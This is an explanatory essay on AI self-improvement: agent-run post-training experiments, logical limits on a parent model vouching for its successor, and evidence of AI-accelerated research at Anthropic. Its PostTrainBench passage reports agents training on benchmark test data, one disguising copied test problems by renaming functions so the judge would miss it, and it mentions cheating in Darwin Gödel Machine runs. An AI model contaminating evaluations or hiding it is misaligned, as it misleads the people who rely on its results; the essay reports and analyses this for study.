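The 76% figure also depends on whether NVIDIA's assistant has its reasoning mode on. Huang and colleagues turned it off, since that came closest to how the agents' models worked. With reasoning on, the assistant scored 74.7 on IFBench instead of 33.3, and 75.3 on GPQA Diamond instead of 66.0. Measured against those higher scores, the Astra-trained model's progress drops from 69% to 21% on IFBench and from 61% to 52% on GPQA Diamond. Turning reasoning off makes the comparison fairer in computing time, but the 76% then doesn't measure progress toward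 the best results NVIDIA's post-training could achieve.

After correction for length and formatting, the Astra-trained model scored 1,095 points in the human votes and NVIDIA's assistant scored 1,094. The 95% interval for NVIDIA's assistant is 990 to 1,200, so the votes are consistent with a true lead of 100 points for either one. The correction matters because voters favoured longer answers, which won 81% of decisive votes when they were more than 6.7 times as long as the other answer.

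The instructions didn't mention safety, and some of the models became less safe. On StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, the base model scored 16.9. The models trained by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, SpaceXSI's Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4. They refused 54% to 64% of the requests, close to the base model's 61%, but the base model's other answers were seldom useful. These three agents made their models more competent without teaching them to refuse more often. NVIDIA's assistant refused 99% of the requests.

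### Training on the votes

In a second stage, each agent had three more days, about 500 GPU-hours, and the records of 213 to 276 contests involving its own model. Each record contained the questions, both models' answers, and the vote. Visitors then voted on the ten new models in a second arena. Only NVIDIA's assistant was in both arenas, so Huang and colleagues tracked each model by its style-adjusted gap to that assistant.

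Eight of the ten agents narrowed the gap, and the median gain was 28 points. This is weaker evidence than ten independent comparisons would give, because all ten gaps are measured from the rating of NVIDIA's assistant, and an error in that rating shifts them all. The rating fell from 1,094 to 1,054 between the arenas, although the assistant was unchanged. Ratings are relative to the other models in the arena, so the fall could be due to better opponents or to luck. Judging by the published intervals, the standard error of the change is about 60 points, about twice the median gain.

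The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, 172 points, and luck in the reference is a poor explanation for that gain. The model's median answer grew from 61 tokens in the first arena, where it came last, to 508 in the second.

It's also unclear how much the votes contributed, since every agent got extra training time along with them. MiniMax M3.1 Flash comes closest to a control because it left the votes out of the training data. It trained its model on that model's own answers to public prompts, and the model still gained 68 points, the third-largest improvement.

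Some agents learned sensible things from the records, such as that people disliked incomplete answers, repetition and needless refusals. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged longer answers. GPT-6 Astra wrote 76 corrected answers to questions from the contests and trained its model on them. The model's median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305, and it stayed level with NVIDIA's assistant.

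### Which measure shows a better successor

Benchmark scores barely changed in the second stage. Median progress rose for six of the ten models, and the typical change was two points of the gap. The changes in benchmark scores and human ratings had a correlation of −0.19. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5, so the result rules out a close link between the two but not a moderate one.

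Whether the second version of the MiniMax-trained model is better than the first depends on its use, because the measures diverged widely. The model gained 68 points with voters but lost 18 points of benchmark progress. Much of the loss came from formatting. On GPQA Diamond, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program reads, up from 80 in the first stage. A person could still find the answer in many of them, but software that relied on that line could not. The model's score for harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5, but its score for honesty under pressure also rose, from 63.0 to 79.3.

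Benchmarks and style-adjusted votes agreed fairly well about the ten models in the first stage, with a correlation of 0.72, but the correlation was only 0.30 in the second. The agents' models were closer together in the second stage, spanning 132 rating points instead of 208, so errors and differences in what the two methods measure had more influence on the ranking. This is a difficulty for self-improvement, which depends on judging small changes from one version to the next.

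The agents' own tests were often worse guides. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, with 981 GPU-hours unused, because its model had answered 59 of 60 questions on a test that Gemini had put together. That model closed 41% of the gap to NVIDIA's assistant. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had a language model compare its second-stage model with the previous version on 34 contests that MiMo had held back. The second-stage model won five, lost one and tied 28. But its accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias that the comparison didn't cover, had fallen to 56.5%, from 84.7% in the first stage.

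Style-adjusted votes seem the better main measure for an assistant that people will use, with benchmarks and safety tests to cover what voters don't see. Neither votes nor benchmarks are enough to judge a successor that has to build the next model, because none of the 20 benchmarks or the voters' questions required a model to train another.

### When the agent knows the test

Telling an agent which measure will be used makes it easier to train the model, but also easier to cheat. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model, the name of one benchmark and ten hours on a single processor. Its four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations.

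The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official assistants built from the same base models averaged 51.1%. Without any training, the base models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so showing them what an answer should look like was enough to get about two-thirds of the best agent's gain. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach about 30% mainly by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers.

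The 23.2% combines the scores of separate models, each trained for one benchmark, whereas each official assistant had to handle all seven and many other tasks. This specialisation explains how agents could sometimes beat the official assistants. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, where Google's own assistant scored 67%. A team building a general assistant would not have put all its effort into that skill.

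The same agent also broke the rules on that benchmark. The test questions are publicly available in a dataset labelled "train", and the agent trained three of the four base models on them in at least one run each. An AI judge looked for such cases, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a run the judge cleared. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes.

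Claude Opus 4.6 had the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. In one, it copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, but their results give only mixed support, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no violations. In RSI Arena, where the agents didn't know which benchmarks would be used, Huang and colleagues searched 37 million training records and found no agent that had trained on a test set. GPT-6 Astra and MiMo removed benchmark questions they had found in public data. The two experiments used different agents and penalties, so keeping the benchmarks secret may not be the only reason for the difference in violations.

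Scores have risen since March. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% with Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, compared with 44.8% for the official assistant. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than the official assistant on function calling (93.5% to 84.0%) but lower on ArenaHard, the creative-writing benchmark (13.6% to 49.2%). This is roughly the pattern one would expect from the difficulties of self-judging, since a program can check a function call but a writing test needs a judge of quality.

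### Gains in one subject and losses in another

A successor that has to replace its parent must be good at a wide range of subjects. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve one model in five subjects at once. In each of five rounds, the agent picked training data from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, and chose which earlier checkpoint to continue from. It then saw the new model's scores on a practice test in every subject. Final scores came from separate questions the agent never saw.

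The strongest agent was Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The table gives its results with Ministral-3-3B, averaged over three repetitions, for the round with the highest practice score.

| Subject | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 23.65 | 38.46 | +14.8 |
| Code | 26.69 | 39.26 | +12.6 |
| Finance | 17.62 | 19.63 | +2.0 |
| Science | 27.65 | 29.00 | +1.4 |
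| Mathematics | 38.92 | 34.64 | −4.3 |

The trained model scores 5.3 points higher on average, but neither model ranks above the other under the rule that a better system must do at least as well at everything. Part of the gain in medicine came from better formatting, because the original model often failed to end its answer with the letter of an option.

Opus 5 gained an average of 2.3 points across three base models and all five subjects, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6. A DeepSeek model in an open-source harness called CheetahClaw lost 0.3. Scores fell most in mathematics. With the base model Olmo-3-7B, even CheetahClaw's best round for mathematics was 16.2 points below the starting score.

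More rounds didn't reliably help. For seven of the nine pairings of agent and base model, the round with the best practice score was not the last one. On the hidden questions, 24 of those pairings' 35 subject scores were lower after the last round than after the round with the best practice score. Luck in selecting that earlier round is unlikely to explain the drop, since the hidden questions weren't used to choose it. A gate that returned the round with the best practice score would have avoided many of these losses, though it would still have accepted the fall in mathematics.

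Wang and colleagues also had one DeepSeek model train Qwen3-4B in three different harnesses. The average gain was 4.3 points in OpenAI's Codex harness, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw. They did only one run with each, but the spread is larger than the difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In such a loop, the model and its harness do the training together, so a successor that consists only of new weights may lack some of its predecessor's skill at training.

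### Following a recipe and choosing a direction

The agents in these experiments mostly applied known methods competently. On PostTrainBench, every agent relied mainly on training the model to reproduce example answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second step. In RSI Arena, all ten agents began with public collections of example answers, most often one called Tülu 3, and six then trained their models on preferences.

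The agents' engineering was sometimes impressive. When the standard training software ran out of memory, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 wrote its own version, which ran about seven times faster. The agents' decisions about where to spend effort were less impressive. The correlation between GPU-hours and human rating was −0.21, and voters preferred Gemini 3.8 Flash's model, made with 19 GPU-hours, to two models whose agents had used about 1,000 each.

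Each agent in the five-subject study also favored certain datasets. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between the datasets used in two runs, from 0 for no shared datasets to 1 for identical lists. The overlap averaged 0.24 for two runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents. It was no higher when two runs of the same agent also shared a base model, although an experienced engineer would presumably choose different data for a model weak in mathematics than for one weak in medicine. The agents also brought in fewer new datasets as the rounds went on.

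Open-ended research requires more of this judgment because nobody supplies the target. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the unpublished papers rejected both of the agents' papers. These researchers knew the questions unusually well, which made them demanding judges, but they may also have preferred their own answers. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but the result fits the training experiments, in which the agents were better at carrying out a plan than at deciding what was worth doing.

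### The missing generation

None of these experiments compared a trained model with the model that had trained it. In RSI Arena, the ten trained models competed with each other and with NVIDIA's assistant, but GPT-6 Astra and the other trainers were never tested on the benchmarks or judged by the voters. The 76% measures the distance to NVIDIA's assistant, which people had made from the same base model, and not the distance between a successor and its parent. That second distance is probably very large, because the parents were frontier models and the trained models had 30 billion weights or fewer.

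None of the experiments gave a trained model the job of training the next one either. Huang and colleagues state that the models behind the agents stayed unchanged, and leave it to future work to have improved models do the next round of research. The experiments demonstrate one generation of post-training, in which the agents relied on base models that companies had pre-trained and on data that other people had collected.

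*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system meant to supply part of what is missing. The system generates many runnable post-training tasks and records agents working on them, so that a model can be trained on the records to do post-training itself. A model that learned this way could take over the trainer's job. For the process to continue, it would then have to train another model that was at least as good a trainer as itself.

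A direct test would give the parent and the successor the same base model, harness and budget, have each train a model, and compare the trained models on held-out tasks. The runs would have to be repeated because scores vary between them. On PostTrainBench, full runs with Claude Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so each system would need about seven runs for a 2-point difference to equal two standard errors. At the prices Rank and colleagues give, those 14 runs would cost roughly $22,000, less than half of the approximately $47,000 that Huang and colleagues estimate for their whole study.

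Money is therefore not the main obstacle to the test. The trained models are probably too weak for the job. On PostTrainBench, even Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2 Thinking did not improve the base models on average, and many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended early without a usable model. A small assistant trained in six days would probably fail too, and the comparison would then confirm only that the parent is far ahead. An informative test needs a successor close to its parent's level, and training one takes a base model and computing power on the scale that the leading AI companies use for their own models.

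## Whether a parent can prove that its successor is better

A parent that could prove that its successor is better wouldn't need repeated runs or a held-out test, but logic limits what such proofs can achieve. The main results concern idealised agents that have unlimited time and draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. These results don't apply directly to language models, but they show which guarantees even a perfect reasoner can't have.

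### Ordinals as a measure of intelligence

In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) argues that an idealised AI can't create a more intelligent one without outside help. The measure he uses there ranks agents by what they know, whereas his voting comparators rank them by the reward they earn.

The measure uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal greater than every whole number is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω². A sequence of ordinals can increase forever, but every decreasing sequence ends after finitely many steps, however high it starts. For example, the first step down from ω must land on a whole number, such as a million, and then at most a million steps remain.

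In Alexander's system, a computer program is a notation for an ordinal if all its outputs are too. The program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs stand for.

| Program | Its outputs | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | None | 0 |
| Prints the first program | The notation for 0 | 1 |
| Prints the second program | The notation for 1 | 2 |
| Runs a loop that never ends | The notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on | ω |
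| Prints the loop | The notation for ω | ω+1 |

Alexander calls an agent truthful if everything it knows is true. He defines a truthful agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal it knows a notation for. If an agent recognised every notation for a whole number but not the loop, its intelligence would be ω. If it also recognised the loop but nothing higher, its intelligence would be ω+1.

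Alexander argues that this measures something real because an agent can keep repeating one method to reach larger ordinals, but getting much further takes a new idea, and therefore some creativity and ability to generalise. No agent can recognise every notation, because a program that listed them all would itself be a notation, so the ordinal it stood for would have to be greater than itself. He concedes that an agent could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures.

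### Why the child ranks below its parent

Suppose an agent X creates an agent Y, and X knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. The proof that X is more intelligent has five steps:

1. X considers the list that Y would produce if it spent eternity naming every notation it knows. Y is a program, so X can write another program, P, that outputs this list. To do so, X only has to insert Y's code into a simulator.
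2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything on the list is a notation.
3. A program that outputs only notations is itself a notation, so X knows that P is a notation.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those on the list. By definition, that ordinal is Y's intelligence.
5. X's intelligence is greater than any ordinal for which X knows a notation, so it is greater than Y's.

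X never has to run P, so it doesn't matter if Y is too slow or too complicated to simulate. Creating Y partly at random doesn't help either. If X knows that Y is truthful, but not which of ten possible agents Y is, then X must know that all ten are truthful, so all ten rank below X.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander 2019) gives an earlier and more formal version of the proof. In it, X "totally endorses" Y when X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. If every AI in a lineage totally endorsed the next, their intelligence would fall with each generation. The paper measures intelligence with ordinals, which can't keep falling forever, so the lineage would have to end. This conclusion isn't about intelligence, so it holds even if one rejects the measure.

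The descendants could still seem to be improving, because the measure ignores speed. A child might be faster than its parent and better at practical problems while knowing less mathematics. A parent could also make an endless series of children, each more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the parent. For example, a parent with an intelligence of ω+1 could make children with intelligences of 1, 2, 3 and so on.

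Alexander compares his result to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which holds that no organism can fertilise itself for endless generations without an occasional cross with another. A cross also offers AI a way around this result. Suppose X and another agent, X′, each write part of Y's code and keep that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust Y. But neither knows the whole code, so the proof fails at the first step, and Y may be more intelligent than either parent.

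The secrecy doesn't make Y more capable. If X later read the other half of the code while still knowing that Y was truthful, X would learn enough to rank above Y. Y would also rank below an ancestor that created both parents, if that ancestor could work out Y's code and truthfulness from those of the parents.

### A better child that the parent can't vouch for

The theorem applies only to a child that the parent knows to be truthful. A parent working alone can still create a more intelligent child if it doesn't need to know that the child is truthful.

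Suppose X is truthful and knows its own code. It creates Y by copying this code and adding only the belief that everything an agent with X's code knows is true. This belief is correct, so Y is truthful too. Y also knows X's code and knows that X is truthful, so by Alexander's theorem Y is more intelligent than X. Y could use the same method to create a still more intelligent child, and so on.

X can't know that Y is truthful, because that would require knowing that X itself is truthful. The logician William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that an idealised mechanical agent can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. From X's point of view, adding the belief is risky. If X had added a false mathematical belief instead, Y would have drawn further false conclusions from it.

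In a 2019 paper, Alexander treats his result as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He argues that a parent that wants an intelligent child will design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods, and so will presumably know that the child is truthful. This step is weak because the parent may try to design a truthful child and fail. The developers of a language model can read all its weights, but they can't prove that it will never make a false mathematical claim, and current models do make them. The theorem doesn't limit how intelligent such a model can be.

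A child can also learn from the world after its parent creates it. Alexander replies that the child will have made only finitely many observations at any moment, and that someone could tell the parent about them. But the parent would then have had outside help too, so the result doesn't show that the child ranks below the parent as it was when it created the child.

### The Gödel machine

A parent may not need to know that everything its successor believes is true. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) requires proof only that a change is useful. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms, the statements it assumes without proof, describe its hardware, its initial code, the resources each operation uses, the rewards it is trying to earn and whatever its designers assume about the environment.

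The search produces possible rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing with the current code. Utility means future reward or another goal its designers have written down. Continuing includes looking for better rewrites, so switching must have a higher expected utility than waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted rewrite "globally optimal". This optimality is relative to the axioms and the current search method, so a better program may still exist.

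Some improvements are easy to prove. The machine might show that a rewrite will double the speed of part of its proof search, and that the time saved will far exceed the time needed to make the change. It only has to prove that making the change has higher expected utility than not making it, without calculating either value. This is compatible with Alexander's theorem, because a faster machine can earn more reward without having more mathematical knowledge.

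The search for a proof can take extremely long. Schmidhuber's initial method divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones a larger share. If the language has ten instructions, a given 20-instruction program gets about one part in 10^20 of the time. A program that needed one second to write its proof would therefore take roughly three trillion years to finish. The machine might speed up the search by rewriting it, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite was useful.

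The machine also has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove. People adopt unproven improvements all the time, and most progress in machine learning has come from trying changes and measuring the results. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that the restriction isn't worrying because humans can't do much about such improvements either. To prove that a newly trained language model will write better software, the machine would need axioms from which it could predict how training affects behaviour on new tasks. Nobody has such axioms, which is a good reason for the Darwin Gödel Machine to use tests instead.

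### Löb's theorem

It is harder to prove that a rewrite is better if the machine can rewrite itself again afterward. The new version will act on its own proofs, so the current version has to show that those proofs will lead to good actions. The obvious way is to show that whatever the new version proves is true.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, limits this kind of argument. Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement. The sentence "if T proves P, then P" looks harmless, but T can prove it only if T also proves P itself. The proof uses a statement L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a statement exists. The argument then runs as follows:

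1. Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. If T proved L, it would also prove "if T proves L, then P", which is equivalent to L. It could also confirm that it had proved L. From these two results, it would prove P.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
4. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then P".
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
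6. T can confirm that it has proved L, so by step 4 it proves P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If P is "0 = 1", the sentence "if T proves P, then P" means that T never proves 0 = 1. T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used Löb's theorem to describe a difficulty for self-modifying AI, which they called the Löbian obstacle. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, which approve others in turn. According to *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, such an agent trusts its successors if it can formally prove that their conclusions will be true.

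Suppose a parent controls a reactor and takes an action only if it can prove in a formal theory T that the action is safe. Before handing control to a successor that follows the same rule with the same T, the parent must prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It can prove that the successor will act only on a proof of safety, but it must also prove that an action is safe if T proves it safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a particular action only if it can prove that the action is safe. So the parent would have to check in advance every action the successor might take, but a successor is useful largely because it can find actions that the parent hasn't considered.

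The parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let level 0 be ordinary arithmetic, and let each higher level add the principle that whatever the level below proves is true. A parent at level 10 can trust a successor at level 9, which can trust one at level 8, and so on. The tenth successor is at level 0, so there is no lower level for its own successor to use. Starting at level ω, which is above every finite level, doesn't solve the problem, because the first successor has to be at a particular finite level.

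An agent that expects to rewrite itself a million times could start at level one million. The proofs needed to run a reactor probably don't depend on the difference between that level and the next, so the loss might never matter. But the agent still couldn't justify trusting a successor exactly like itself, which is strange if it already relies on its own reasoning.

### Partial remedies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper offers technical ways around the obstacle. One is an endless chain of theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. The theories behave as if they were counting down from a number K, which encodes the first contradiction in standard set theory. Almost all mathematicians believe that no such contradiction exists. If they are right, the countdown never ends. But the theories can't prove that K doesn't exist, which allows each one to prove that the next is consistent.

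Consistency is a weaker guarantee than truth. If a theory is consistent, its claims that something will never happen are true, at least in a world that a program can describe exactly. If the theory proved that a reactor would never overheat and the reactor did overheat, arithmetic could verify the overheating, and the theory would contradict itself. But a consistent theory's claims that something will eventually happen can still be false. Alexander mentions other endless chains of theories, and says they don't conflict with his theorem because they work only in languages weaker than the one his agents need.

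Another remedy, called parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory. The theory contains an unspecified whole number κ and a limited form of self-trust: if κ is above zero, anything the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Each agent acts only if it can prove that the reactor will stay safe for the next κ steps. The parent can conclude that a successor that takes over after one step will keep the reactor safe for κ − 1 more. Adding the current step gives κ steps, so the parent can approve the successor. The proof works for any finite number of steps, but the agent still can't trust everything its theory proves.

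Too much self-trust causes a different problem. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that, in one formal model, simple approaches either run into the Löbian obstacle and can't justify even obviously safe rewrites, or allow the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task forever. For example, an agent that has to press a button at some point might leave the job to its successor, reasoning that the successor will make sure it gets done. Each successor reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button.

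*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviews this work. The term, which refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, means reasoning reliably about future versions of oneself that may be far more intelligent. A parent that could predict everything its successor would do would already be as intelligent as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in general terms. Similarly, a chess player can be confident of losing to a strong program without being able to predict its moves.

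One design they consider divides the agent into a suggester and a verifier. The suggester can be as complicated as necessary, because it only proposes actions and supplies proofs that they are safe. The verifier allows an action only if the proof is correct, and it can be simple because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

Even this design meets the obstacle. The verifier has to approve replacing the suggester with a better one, which requires a proof that whatever the verifier approves later will be safe. Löb's theorem blocks that kind of proof, even though the replacement seems obviously safe because the same verifier will still check every proposal. Designers could permit all changes to the suggester and none to the verifier. The agent could then keep getting better at finding proofs but never improve its standard for accepting them.

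Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs. They still study such proofs because they know of no better formal model of reasoning about a more intelligent successor.

### Trust without certainty

An agent that reasons with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit the mathematician Stuart Armstrong with this observation, but note that he didn't show that such agents tile. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations.

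A parent can trust a successor whose choices it can't predict. Suppose a parent thinks plan A has a 60% chance of being right and plan B has a 40% chance. If it has to choose now, it will choose A and have a 60% chance of being right. A successor with the same goals will first read an instrument that identifies the right plan 90% of the time. Handing over the decision raises the chance of choosing the right plan from 60% to 90%, even though the parent doesn't know which plan the successor will choose.

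In this example, the successor is better informed but doesn't reason any better. Fallenstein and Soares object that standard expected-utility theory doesn't represent better reasoning, because it assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from its information. A parent choosing between trained models mostly needs to judge their reasoning. It can estimate how reliable that reasoning is from past results, but then its trust again depends on tests.

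### What a parent gives up by testing

Tests let a parent keep a successor that works better for reasons nobody can prove, so testing avoids both the Gödel machine's main restriction and the condition in Alexander's theorem. But the parent can't be certain about cases it didn't test. If a successor makes no serious mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen tasks, the parent can be 95% confident that the successor's rate of serious mistakes is below about 0.1%. A successor with a rate just under that limit would still make nearly 1,000 serious mistakes in a million tasks.

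The estimate is also reliable only if future tasks resemble the tested ones. Ordinary games rarely exposed KataGo's weakness to ring attacks, but a proof that it would always defend its stones correctly would have had to cover those attacks.

The risk grows over many generations. If each successor had a one-in-a-million chance of a serious undetected flaw, a line of a million successors would have about a 63% chance of including at least one with such a flaw. To keep the total risk at 1%, the chance per generation would have to be about one in 100 million, which is far too small to confirm by ordinary testing. A flawed successor may also be worse at choosing the next one.

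A proof guarantees only the property it establishes, and only if its axioms are true. A Gödel machine with the wrong utility function would prove that a rewrite served the wrong goal, and a proof about its code wouldn't cover a hardware fault that the axioms left out. A parent can still prove a few narrow properties and test the rest. For example, a proof that no variant could remove the markers for detecting false claims would have prevented the cheating in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, without requiring any theory of how intelligent the variants were.

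## The loop inside AI companies: its speed and its risks

AI companies already run part of this loop. Their models write code, run experiments and help train their successors, while people choose the research directions and decide what to release. To judge how far the loop has gone, we need to know how much of the work AI does and whether the models are improving faster as a result.

### How much of the work AI does

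Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. A September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure covers work at an automation level Anthropic calls AL4, where people still supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

The experiments on self-judging suggest that a model may overrate the contribution of a similar model. A constant bias of that kind couldn't easily produce a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it could make the current level look higher than it is.

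The share of the work Claude does also differs from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger speed-up has to come partly from Claude helping people with the other 74%.

OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, the first model for which it did so, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). People still choose most of the research questions.

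### METR's measurement of the pace

The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

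METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

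The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and the newer models raised METR's figure to 1.9. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump in the spring rather than a lasting change of pace.

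Other choices of data and method give quite different answers.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR, across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

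METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi raises a third possibility, that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index and has since caught up. Catching up can make one company's line steeper even if the best models keep improving at the same rate.

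The choice of index matters too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools), while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because those skills matter more for building successors. That is a good reason to use it, but a program can check much of the work in those tasks, and METR warns that progress on tasks that can be checked this way may exaggerate progress in general. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also notes that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast.

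### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9 times.

METR reaches this conclusion partly because it is confident that the company didn't speed up by increasing its training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) faster than before. Compute still kept growing and contributing to progress. If, to take an invented figure, half of the old progress came from compute and that half stayed the same, the other half would have had to grow from 0.5 to 1.4 to bring the total to 1.9. Research on software and data would then be producing results 2.8 times as fast. Any steady contribution from compute has the same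 kind of effect.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because one person's gain isn't the company's. The two numbers can both be right. If work that now goes 12 times as fast used to take up 55% of the research time, and everything else, such as waiting for training runs to finish, takes as long as before, the whole process runs only about twice as fast.

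In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report's survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could substantially speed up the work before it could do all of the research.

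The interviews give a more modest picture than the polls. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the 26% of work Claude leads can't explain a doubling by itself.

### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put the factor at less than two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also said the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

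A factor of 1.97 is below two, so the public wording was defensible, but it was a poor guide because readers could have taken it to mean 1.3. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is plausible, but it also means that companies will want to publish less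 of the evidence for a runaway loop as that evidence gets stronger.

### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI made AI self-improvement one of three tracked risks and set two levels for each, based on what a model could do rather than how fast the company is moving. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that has it. A "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then also have sufficient safeguards during development.

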